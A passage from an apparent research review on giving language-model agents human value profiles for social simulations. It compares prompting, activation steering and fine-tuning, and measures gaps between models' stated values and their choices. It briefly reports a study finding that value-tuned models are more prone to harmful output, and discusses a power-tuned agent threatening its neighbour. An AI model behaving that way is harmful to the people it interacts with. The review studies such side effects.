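Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared different ways of giving a model a value profile on the same task. They took 152 profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) answer requests for advice in which values conflict. A language model acting as judge rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The researchers then correlated the resulting ranking of values with the survey respondent's own.

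One prompt describes all 19 values. Another lists only the two that matter most for the question, plus up to two that are relevant but unimportant to the person. To choose them, a program multiplies the person's centred score for each value by the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). For example, Ben, the invented respondent from the background section, is wondering whether to accept a promotion that a friend had hoped for. Achievement gets 1.0 × 1 = 1.0, power gets 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 and benevolence gets −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The prompt therefore lists achievement and power as values to favour and benevolence as one to give little weight. The steering and training conditions use the same two top values.

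| What the model received | Correlation with the person's ranking | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| DPO training | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Activation steering and selected values in prompt | 0.48 | 3.2 |
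| DPO training and selected values in prompt | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Training alone was hardly better than a well-chosen prompt, and combining the two worked best. Demographic details were almost useless. A simulation that pastes an agent's whole profile into its prompt will probably get a result closer to the 0.29. The four conditions that don't require access to the weights ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025), where selected values reached 0.35 and the full profile 0.21.

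These differences were much smaller in human ratings. Fifty-one people rated replies on a six-point scale, giving the targeted values 4.44 without a profile and 4.62 with the selected-values prompt. They didn't rate the values in the trained model's replies, so the evidence for its lead comes from the model judge, whose ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.48.

All methods did worst for people who put self-enhancement first. Jin and colleagues also had the least success with power, whether they prompted or steered the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' helpful, cautious defaults are the cause. If they are right, power-seekers in a simulated society will be milder than their profiles specify, and a norm meant to restrain them may look less necessary than it would be among people.

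A smaller comparison gives training a slight edge. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, had models judge actions that express or violate particular values, and tried to lower the weight that Qwen3-4B (2025) gives to power. On a scale from −1 to 1, prompts with two to eight examples moved it by 0.07 to 0.09 in the intended direction, and DPO by up to 0.125. Supervised fine-tuning managed 0.03 at best and made things worse at four of the six stages the researchers checked. (Their text describes the gain from DPO as "comparable or higher", but in their table its best result is about four times that of supervised fine-tuning.)

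How well prompting works also depends heavily on the model. Prompts against hedonism moved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.65 to 0.83 but GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) by no more than 0.06. Prompts meant to reduce stimulation increased it in GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who changes the model in a simulation therefore has to test the profiles again.

### Side effects on other values and on safety

Some side effects are desirable, since an agent pushed towards power should also care less about universalism if it is to resemble a person. Side effects are a problem when values that should conflict rise or fall together. Jin and colleagues found that Llama-2's vectors for security and self-direction point in similar directions, although the two values belong to opposing groups. Steering an agent towards security could therefore also make it more independent-minded.

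Chen and Shen measured how strongly shifts in different values correlate across scenarios. For Qwen3-4B and power, their index was 0.10 to 0.11 with prompts and 0.12 to 0.16 with DPO, so the slightly larger gain from DPO came with slightly more movement in other values. They presumably left out each value's correlation with itself, since the published formula would otherwise give an index of at least 1. An index of 0.16 would then mean that shifts in two different values typically correlate at only about 0.05.

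Activation steering may be less precise. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studied behaviours in general rather than Schwartz's values, in three models including Gemma-3-4B (March 2025). Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

The side effect that has worried researchers most is reduced safety. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to hold particular values are more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning. On standard safety tests, they were only slightly riskier than models fine-tuned for other purposes, which suggests that fine-tuning itself causes part of the harm. Choi and colleagues attribute the harm to the models writing in accordance with their values, some of which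 lead to harmful text. They propose adding instructions to the prompt as a remedy.

When an agent in a simulated society becomes more aggressive after value tuning, it is hard to say whether this is a defect. An agent tuned to prize power that threatens its neighbour may be doing what its profile implies, in which case adding a safety instruction would make it less faithful to that profile. But if the tuning has also weakened the model's general restraint, even an agent tuned to prize pleasure may threaten people, for reasons unrelated to pleasure. A researcher could check for this by tuning a copy of the model on neutral text and seeing whether it also becomes more aggressive.

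### Cost, and how long a profile lasts

Prompting is by far the easiest method. It works on models whose weights aren't public, and changing a profile means editing a few sentences. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the time and money saved by not fine-tuning as the main advantage of its method. Jin and colleagues' method needs only about a hundred pairs of texts per value, but it also requires access to the model's activations and new vectors for every model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a separate adapter for each value.

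Steering can also make a model less capable, and an agent that can no longer reason about its supplies will make poor decisions whatever its values. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2 answered 48% of the questions correctly without steering, 27% with ungated steering (guessing would give 25%), and 46% with gated steering.

These experiments test a single reply or questionnaire, so they don't show whether a profile lasts through a long simulation. Chen and Shen note that the effects may change over extended use. In a simulated society, the growing record of messages and memories could weaken the influence of a profile given by prompt, although the program can repeat the profile before every decision. Trained weights and steering vectors affect every word the model writes, so their effects might last better. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues,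 who told Llama-2 to play somebody who violates a value while steering it towards that value. Steering overrode the prompt and worked about as well as when the prompt supported it. But a single contrary instruction is a much milder test than a long record of contrary experience, such as memories of generous neighbours going hungry.

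## Whether models choose as their values say

Questionnaire answers and written advice don't show whether a model acting as a resident of a simulated community will share its food or keep it. Researchers have therefore compared models' values with their choices in single decisions. They often call any difference a value-action gap, a term that covers two separate gaps.

A model's choices can conflict with the values it states when it has no assigned profile, or with the values a researcher assigns to it. If GPT-4o has no assigned profile and rates power low, but then picks the domineering option in a dilemma, it has a stated-value gap. If a researcher tells GPT-4o to value power highly and it picks the conciliatory option, it has an assigned-value gap.

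The size of one gap is weak evidence of the size of the other. A model that always acted on its default values would have no stated-value gap, but its assigned-value gap would be large whenever the assigned profile differed from those defaults. A model with no steady priorities of its own might still follow any assigned profile well. The assigned-value gap matters more for simulated societies, but most published tests measure the stated-value gap.

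### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces a test called ValueActionLens. The test combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to get 132 scenarios. It pairs each scenario with each of 56 specific values, such as equality, social power and loyalty, from which Schwartz derives his ten broader ones. For each pair, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

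The model does two tasks. In the first, it takes the role of someone from a given country and rates its agreement with a value in the context of the topic. In the second, it chooses between the two actions. Shen and colleagues worded each task in eight ways and averaged the answers. The prompts assign a nationality but no value profile, so the answers reflect the model's default values, influenced by its associations with the country.

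In one case, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) rejected social power in the scenario of health in Nigeria, then chose the action that expresses it. In the dataset's sample action for this value, somebody decides which health-care provider the family will use and makes sure everyone complies. Suppose the model's averaged answers, on a scale from 0 (agree) to 1 (disagree), were 0.8 for the statement and 0.25 for the choice. These two numbers are invented, but they show how the three metrics work:

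1. **Alignment rate.** The researchers round the answers to 1 and 0, which makes this item a mismatch. They then combine all the items into an F1 score, explained below.
2. **Alignment distance.** This is the absolute difference, |0.8 − 0.25| = 0.55. A value with answers of 0.55 and 0.45 would also count as a mismatch, but its distance would be only 0.1.
3. **Alignment ranking.** The researchers sort the 56 values in a scenario by distance to find the largest gaps. If three values had distances above 0.55, social power would rank fourth.

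All seven models matched their statements on 81% to 86% of the items, although their alignment rates, the headline results, look poor. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) had the lowest, 0.18. The other models were GPT-4o (May 2024), Gemma-2-9B (June 2024), Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

The F1 score explains the discrepancy. Shen and colleagues treat disagreement as the answer to be detected, so

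$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + M}$$

where $D$ is the number of items on which the model disagrees both times and $M$ is the number of mismatches. Items on which the model agrees both times don't enter the formula, although they make up most of the data. The mismatch counts and the F1 scores are enough to reconstruct the rest approximately:

| Items out of 7,392 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
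| Agrees with the value, chooses the action for it | about 5,510 | about 5,820 |
| Agrees with the value, chooses the action against it | 415 | 36 |
| Rejects the value, chooses the action for it | 729 | 1,385 |
| Rejects the value, chooses the action against it | about 740 | about 155 |
| Statement and choice match | 85% | 81% |
| F1 with disagreement as the target | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| F1 with agreement as the target | 0.91 | 0.89 |

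If agreement were the target, both models would score about 0.9, but so would a model that agreed with everything do well. The four counts are more informative than either score. GPT-4o-mini followed its statements 93% of the time when it had endorsed the value, but only about half the time when it had rejected it. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the action that expressed the value almost regardless of what it had said. Claude Sonnet 4 usually erred in the other direction, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches.

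Some of the mismatches probably come from the items. People from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 88% reflected the intended attitude to the value. An error rate of 12% isn't far below the mismatch rates of 14% to 19%. Some actions also have more than one plausible motive. In a work scenario in India, a model that had rejected social power chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. This counts as dominance in the dataset, but a manager might do the same from a sense of responsibility.

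GPT-4o-mini's alignment rate also varied by country, from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines. A simulation of a Philippine community might therefore need its own test, even if the model did well on a test for the United States.

### Advice on real dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built the dataset ValAct-15k for *Knowing But Not Doing* from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each Schwartz value. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions in total.

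In one request, a separated parent is upset that the father will introduce their three-year-old to his new partner without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the earlier agreement, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, and to remind the father of the family's traditions. Insisting on being consulted seems to stand for power, focusing on the bouncy castle for hedonism, and reminding the father of the family's traditions for tradition.

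Ten models answered the questions and the 40-item PVQ. The oldest, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and the newest, including Grok 4 and Kimi K2, in July 2025. Huang and colleagues also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed the attention checks. They calculated how often each model or person chose each value, subtracted the 10% expected by chance, and compared the ten results with that respondent's centred PVQ scores.

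The models' choices were almost identical, with every pair of models correlating at 0.99 or above, whether their developers were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast arises because people answered far fewer questions. Most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings, while each person answered about 107, so each value came up only about 43 times per person. The researchers calculate that an estimate based on so few appearances can be off by as much as 15 percentage points. Participants who saw a question a second time gave the same answer 69% of the time. People surely do differ more than these models, but these figures exaggerate the difference.

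The uniformity still matters for simulations, because filling a society with ten different models wouldn't give it ten different outlooks. Any diversity has to come from the assigned profiles.

Reported and enacted values correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing and acting in both groups. Both correlations appear to come from the groups' average profiles, which have ten points each. With so few points, the usual 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data can't show that people are more consistent than models. The two average profiles were also very similar, correlating at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the choices, so it is unsurprising that 0.32 and 0.41 are close.

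The figure of 0.41 also isn't comparable with the correlations between people's values and behaviour in the background section. Those measure whether people who rate benevolence higher than others do are also more likely to cooperate. The 0.41 measures whether the values a group rates highest are also the ones it chooses most often, which depends heavily on how sensible the options are. If the hedonistic option in a family dispute is usually to ignore the problem, even somebody who loves pleasure will rarely choose it. The prompts also asked the models for the best or "most appropriate" action, which invites good advice whatever the adviser's priorities. This could explain both why the models agreed so closely and why their questionnaire answers predicted their choices so poorly.

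### Picking the fitting option and holding the value

Huang and colleagues also tested assigned values, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). They told the model either to pick the option that best reflects a given value or to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Both prompts defined the value and gave examples.

The models picked the intended option 88.7% of the time in the first condition, and two experts did so 91.3% of the time on a sample of 50 questions. Accuracy fell when the models had to play the person, which Huang and colleagues call role-play resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. Among the questions that a model had answered correctly in the first condition, the drop reached 10%. A drop there is almost unavoidable, because accuracy on those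 questions starts at 100% and any inconsistency between the two conditions lowers it.

The fall was small, and accuracy in the role-play condition was still about 85% on average. Models therefore usually chose as instructed, even though the same kinds of model had own reported values that predicted their choices at only 0.32. The 0.32 result concerns the models' own values, so it isn't evidence that value prompts don't work.

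The test is easy, though, because each question includes an option that a model wrote to express the assigned value, and the agent only has to find it. Huang and colleagues don't list power among the hardest values, whereas models that wrote their own replies struggled with it, as the previous section described. Models may select a domineering act from a list more readily than they come up with one.

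### When an agent follows its profile too closely

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o (May 2024) followed its assigned values more closely than a person probably would. The model plays an IT professional who has spent the day sitting and debugging, has eaten crisps and a burger, and feels groggy and stressed. It can go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep, or meet friends at a bar. The researchers fixed self-direction at 0.9, varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6, and ran 100 trials.

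The agent almost always went to the gym when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and went in 93% of trials at 0.6. In a sample reply with hedonism at 0.4, it reasoned that a workout would restore a sense of control and that the evening wasn't about pleasure. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that real people with this profile would often rest after such a day.

That is plausible, but the example has no human data behind it, and the paper calls it preliminary. Hedonism also stayed below self-direction throughout, so an agent that always served its strongest value would produce the same result. A better objection is that people with the same profile don't all do the same thing. If 100 residents of a simulated town share these scores and 93 or more go to the gym, the town has much less variety than a real one, even though each resident's choice is defensible.

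### How prompted reasoning narrows a population

To compare agents with real people, Zhang, Sun and colleagues assembled 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp (reviews), Reddit (comments) and Foursquare (places visited). Each agent receives a user's history and a value profile that a program inferred from text, and must produce the user's next review, comment or destination. The same program then infers values from the agents' output, and the researchers compare the simulated population with the real one.

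Some of the agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, reasoned about their values before acting. Each of these agents first proposed an action. In each round of reasoning, it proposed two alternatives, scored all three for how well they fit its values, and kept the best. This table shows how the population changed with the number of rounds. A spread of 100% means the agents varied as much as the real users.

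| Rounds of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, average of ten values | 107% | 76% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Spread, power | 41% | 37% | 26% | 22% | 9% |
| Spread, benevolence | 87% | 16% | 5% | 38% | 1% |
| Spread, security | 219% | 173% | 148% | 154% | 125% |
| How much more extreme the average is than in people (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

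(The paper calls the spread a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another.)

Members of the population become more alike, and their average moves towards one end of the scale. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this polarisation, although the population doesn't split into two camps. The loss of variety is large for most values, but the average shifts by less than a tenth of a point on a scale two points wide. After eight rounds, security, conformity and tradition still varied more than among real users.

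The procedure probably explains much of the narrowing. In every round, the agent keeps the action that it thinks most clearly expresses its values. An agent that prizes power, for example, would replace a mild complaint with a stern one, then replace that with a threat. Repeating this selection favours stereotypes. A model that simply thinks for longer before answering may behave differently, so the result doesn't show that newer models, which reason at length by default, must produce narrower populations.

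*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a different kind of reasoning closes the gap between a model's stated values and its actions. The model rates the ten values by whether it would encourage them when advising a user. It then replies to the user twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. The paper's conclusion is in its subtitle, "When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions".

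### A verifier trained on human behaviour

To remedy this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues take the final choice away from the model that proposes the actions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) on the records to propose candidate actions. A separate network, the verifier, scores each candidate from the situation, the value profile and the action, and the program carries out the highest-scoring one. With the verifier, the weight of each value can change with the situation. For example, hedonism could count for more than usual after an exhausting day.

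To train the verifier, the researchers generated five candidates for a situation and compared them with what the real user had written or done. They took the candidate with the most similar wording and the one with the least similar wording, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{most}} - s_{\text{least}})$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the verifier gives the more similar candidate 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes it to correct the order. The loss therefore rewards resemblance to the real person. It doesn't directly reward expressing a value, which helps to avoid caricature but also means that a high score isn't proof of a value-driven choice.

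The researchers tested the system on users whose records they had left out of training:

| Agent | Yelp star rating correct | Reddit attitude correct | Type of next place correct | Spread of values compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, role-play prompt | 35% | 40% | 5% | +10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no rounds of reasoning | 36% | 38% | 4% | +7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four rounds | 42% | 31% | 2% | −41% |
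| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 43% | 52% | 23% | +28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with verifier | 47% | 53% | 32% | +1% |

The full system did best on all four measures, though prompted reasoning beat it at matching the sentiment of Yelp reviews (38% against 36%). Most of its lead over the prompted agents comes from fine-tuning on human records, particularly on Reddit, where the verifier added only one percentage point. The verifier helped more with predicting where people go next. The systems compared differ in both model and method, so the results don't show how well GPT-4o-mini would have done with the same training.

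Large errors can cancel out when averaged, as in the last column. The agent without reasoning rounds looks nearly human there, at +7%, but the previous table shows that its spread was 41% of the human level for power and 219% for security. The verifier's +1% might also be the result of errors cancelling out.

Even the best agent guessed the star rating wrong more than half the time. That may be acceptable for a simulated society, since testing a policy depends more on getting the right mix of responses than on predicting each individual's. The data requirement is harder to meet, because researchers have restaurant reviews but seldom have records of how people behave under a norm that doesn't exist yet.

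### From multiple choice to executable tasks

In all these tests, the model answers in text and takes no action. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 394 software environments in which an agent can act, and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, and the way the agent does the task shows which value it puts first. In an invented example, an agent arranging a team's travel could book everything at once, or first ask each traveller what they need.

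A model judge, DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025), reads the full record of what the agent did. For each of the two values it has a list of observable behaviours, and it scores each behaviour 0, 1 or 2. The agent's adherence to a value in one task is

$$A = R \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the score for behaviour $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $R$ is the top of the scale. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the fraction is 5/8, or 6.25 on a ten-point scale. The researchers then rank the values by treating each task as a match between two of them. Each value gets a strength $\theta$ such that value $v$ beats value $u$ with probability $\theta_v/(\theta_v+\theta_u)$. If security beats hedonism in three quarters of their matches, its strength is three times as great.

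Dong and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 (early 2026), the same items as both multiple-choice questions and executable tasks. The models ranked the values differently in the two formats. The paper also proves that two ways of measuring values agree if and only if they yield the same distribution of evidence. It presents this as a theorem that agents' values aren't identical to those of their underlying models, but the evidence that the measurements differ in practice comes from the experiments.

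Results from the two benchmarks also suggest that models' choices differ from their stated values, although the benchmarks tested different models. On the PVQ, Huang and colleagues' ten models gave priority to self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and most showed little preference for security. In Dong and colleagues' tasks based on the PVQ's values, 14 models adhered most to security, and benevolence came third from last. Someone who chose a model for its benevolent questionnaire answers could therefore get an agent that mostly chooses the safe option.

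The harness, the program that runs the agent and supplies its tools, standing instructions and memory, also affects how closely a model adheres to a value. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all from early 2026, in four harnesses. A model's highest and lowest adherence to the same value across the four differed by more than one point in 74% of cases and by more than two points in 26%. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity rose from seventh place to second when the researchers replaced a basic loop with OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Some harnesses moved different models in opposite directions, so researchers can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from the results for others.

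The researchers also tested the same three models with five moral values from another theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), assigning each model an order of priority far from its usual one. With an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values landed in exactly the assigned place, barely better than the average of one expected from a random order. The prompt did move some values in the intended direction. In GPT-5.4, care rose from fifth to second place, though it should have come first.

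A skill, which is a package of instructions that the harness makes available to the agent, worked much better than prompts, putting 3.7 of the five values in the right place. That figure covers only three models and uses the best of three harnesses for each, which favours the skill. The weak result for prompts contrasts sharply with the 85% in ValAct-15k, where the agent had one value to express and could pick a ready-made option.

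An agent whose questionnaire answers match its profile may therefore still not act on that profile in the simulation. A better check beforehand would be to run one agent at a time in the simulation's own program, offer it the actions it will have later, such as giving resources away or attacking, and compare its choices with and without the profile. Repeating each decision many times would also show whether agents with the same profile vary as people do.

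## Pairs of agents: shared values, trust and cooperation

When two agents talk, their value profiles can affect what they think of each other as well as what they do. Psychologists have found that people tend to trust and feel close to those who share their values. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) tested whether this also holds for language-model agents. Its simulated society has only two agents, who hold a short conversation and then rate each other. There are no norms, and the agents lose nothing by anything they do.

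### Choosing a model and a prompt

Sakamoto and colleagues first looked for the model and prompt that gave them the most control over an agent's values. They compared GPT-4o (May 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Each prompt described a person who attributes "extremely more importance" to a value. The researchers varied whether the prompt addressed the model as that person or used the third person, whether it defined the value, and whether it appeared in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or at the start of the user's message. They tested all eight versions in English and Japanese, for each of the ten Schwartz values and for the four higher-order groups.

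For each prompt, the model answered the 40-item PVQ 50 times, one item at a time. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a controllability score for each value $V$:

$$C_V = \text{mean rating of the items for } V - \text{mean rating of all other items}$$

Suppose a model told to prize power rates the three power items 6, 6 and 5, which become 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.93. If its ratings of the other 37 items average 2, or 0.2 after rescaling, the score is 0.73. This table gives each model's best average over the ten values:

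| Model | Best score, English | Best score, Japanese | Prompts with a score, English | Prompts with a score, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.70 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.51 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Some prompts have no score because the researchers dropped a combination if the model failed to answer at least 10% of the items properly in the first round. More prompts failed in Japanese than in English, and the researchers suggest this is because models learn from Japanese text to avoid direct assertions. But most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, since Claude usually failed in English too and Gemini failed on the same two prompts in both languages.

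The best wording also depended on the model. Gemini did better when the prompt addressed it as "you", while GPT-4o did better when the prompt described a third person. Adding a definition to Gemini's best English prompt raised its score from 0.73 to 0.82, but definitions made little difference to GPT-4o.

Sakamoto and colleagues then built all their agents from the highest-scoring combinations, so every agent in the main experiment ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This selection rule has no minimum score. The selected Japanese prompt, at 0.70, scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o's best English prompt, which was not selected. Because the rule uses an average over ten values, it would also allow agents assigned the value of power even if the model expressed that value badly. The researchers didn't check individual agents or give them the PVQ again after the conversations.

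The rule also favours exaggeration. An agent can score 1 only if it gives the highest rating to every item for its own value and the lowest to every other item. Anna, the invented respondent from the background section, rates benevolence at the top of the scale but would score only 0.22, because she also cares about other things. The most controllable agents are therefore much more single-minded than most people.

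### Ten turns of conversation

The ten values make 55 pairs, including the ten in which both agents hold the same value. The four higher-order groups make another ten. Each pair had ten conversations on each of two topics: each other's hobbies, and what to prioritise in a home they were going to share, such as price, location or size. After five turns each, both agents saw the transcript and rated their trust in their partner on a five-point scale with three items, such as "Can be relied upon". They rated closeness by picking one of seven drawings of two circles that overlap to different degrees.

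The researchers measured similarity by the positions of two agents' assigned values on Schwartz's circle. Two agents count as highly similar if their values are the same or belong to the same higher-order group, such as power and achievement. They count as dissimilar if their values come from opposing groups, such as power and universalism. All other pairs are in between.

| | English, housing | English, hobbies | Japanese, housing | Japanese, hobbies |
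|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (1 to 5)** | | | | |
| Same value | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Same group | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| In between | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposing groups | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Closeness (1 to 7)** | | | | |
| Same value | 6.34 | 5.85 | 6.01 | 5.93 |
| Same group | 5.88 | 4.09 | 5.91 | 5.82 |
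| In between | 5.19 | 3.61 | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Opposing groups | 4.78 | 2.31 | 5.81 | 5.59 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Sakamoto and colleagues don't report a significance test or a standardised effect size for similarity. The two "gap" rows give estimates based on their published figures, calculated as the difference between same-value and opposing pairs divided by the standard deviation across all pairs. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large, so the English effects are very large. They aren't comparable with effects in people. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that agents' responses vary 20 to 300 times less than people's, and dividing by a smaller spread makes the same difference look bigger.

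In English, trust and closeness fall steadily as the agents' values become less similar. The pattern is weaker in Japanese, and in three of the four comparisons agents with opposing values rated each other slightly higher than pairs of intermediate similarity did. The paper reports that ratings rose with similarity regardless of language or topic. This is true of agents with higher-order values, but only partly true of agents with one of the ten values.

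Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the high, uniform Japanese ratings reflect a culture that emphasises harmony. A simpler explanation is that the Japanese prompts controlled the agents' values less well, so pairs meant to have opposing values were less opposed. The closeness ratings were also already high, at about 5.8 out of 7 in the housing conversations, which left little room for similarity to raise them.

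The topics raise a similar problem. The opening line of the housing conversation mentions "the house we're going to live in together", which tells the agents that they are close, whatever they go on to say. This may explain why the ratings were higher after the housing conversation than after the hobby conversation. The paper instead interprets the higher ratings as a sign that the simulation captures how relationships develop, because it treats the hobby conversation as an early stage of a relationship and the housing conversation as a later one.

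### Recall or mechanism

The paper concludes that such simulations are a viable platform for testing theories from social science. But a test must be able to contradict the theory, and it isn't clear that this one could. Gemini's training data almost certainly includes the idea that people trust others who share their values, in psychology papers, novels and advice columns. After a transcript of two people who want different things and a question about trust, a low rating is the natural way to continue the text. The simulation would probably support the theory even if it were false, as long as most people wrote that it was true.

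Alternatively, the ratings may follow from the agents' goals. An agent that values pleasure might conclude from the conversation that a partner who values conformity would make a tiresome housemate, and so decline to rely on it. In the English housing conversations, agents with hedonism gave partners with conformity the lowest possible trust rating. Both explanations require the agent to recognise its partner's values, so evidence that models can do this doesn't settle which is correct. Models do seem able to. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* reports high recognition when one model inferred a value from a text that another model had written to express it, though self-enhancement was the hardest to identify.

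The easiest way to separate them is to skip the conversation, give Gemini only the two values and ask it to predict the ratings. If its predictions matched the table, the simulation would have added nothing to what the model could already predict. But the predictions may not match, since *Automated Social Science* (2024) claims that simulations can draw out information that the model couldn't supply beforehand.

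Changing the supposed cause would be more informative. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern doesn't identify the rule that produced it, and instead measures what happens when the researcher changes the candidate rule. Here, a researcher could keep the rater's profile fixed and swap in a different partner's half of the conversation, or keep the transcript and falsely tell the rater that the partner shares its values. If the false label raised trust even though the partner had argued against everything the rater wants, that would suggest a learned rule about similarity.

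The best test is a case where the two explanations predict different results. Suppose two agents both value power and must decide which of them will control the household budget. The rule that similar people trust each other predicts high trust, but each agent wants control over people and resources and so has good reason to distrust a partner who wants the same. The published averages combine all ten same-value pairs, so they could easily hide low trust between agents who value power.

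Sakamoto and colleagues used none of these controls, and no follow-up seems to have applied them to this simulation. Their check that agents with higher-order values gave similar ratings to agents with the matching basic values doesn't replace the controls. The correlations for trust are high, from 0.79 to 0.94, but the higher-order prompts simply list the basic values, so the same model would probably respond similarly to both, whatever the reason for its ratings.

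A further weakness is that an agent risks nothing by giving a high trust rating. Jia et al., in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, measured trust with the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to send, the amount is multiplied, and the other player decides how much to return. They found that GPT-4 (March 2023) behaved much as people do. The Trust Game is famous, so here too the model may be recalling its training data. But having Sakamoto and colleagues' agents play the game after their conversations would at least show whether they act on the trust they report.

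The simulation is more convincing as a source of hypotheses. Agents with self-transcendence or conservation values tended to trust each other more, while those with self-enhancement or openness values had trouble building trust, especially with dissimilar partners. Sakamoto and colleagues propose testing this pattern in people. The results also show that value prompts can change how agents see one another, so agents with similar profiles in a larger simulated society might form cliques even if no norm encourages them.

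### The pull of default values

Every agent in these conversations had an assigned value, so there is no baseline pair to show how much of the warmth in the Japanese ratings came from the profiles and how much from Gemini's usual politeness.

Tang and Yeh (2026), in *CoopValue*, study how models behave by default, without assigned value profiles. They wrote 1,778 cooperative scenarios that cover every pairwise conflict among the ten Schwartz values, and tested 24 models from eight families. The scenarios involve three types of cooperation: reciprocal, where each side helps the other; coopetitive, where the partners are also rivals; and altruistic, where one side helps without expecting a return. If the scenarios are spread evenly across the 45 value pairs and three types, each combination has about 13.

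For example, a colleague might ask an agent for its notes just before a deadline, so that the agent has to choose between benevolence (sharing them) and achievement (keeping them). The agent might share if the colleague will return the favour next week, refuse if both are candidates for the same promotion, and share if the colleague is about to leave the company. Such an agent has no single default preference between the two values. Tang and Yeh compare models' preferences across the three types of cooperation and conclude that researchers should assess these preferences in interactive settings where the context matters.

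CoopValue covers every pair of values, including compatible neighbours such as power and achievement. Testing such a pair requires an invented situation in which the two values conflict, and a model's choice may then depend more on the details of that situation than on the values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) instead uses only 12 pairs, all from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. However, agents in a simulated society will also face situations in which compatible values conflict.

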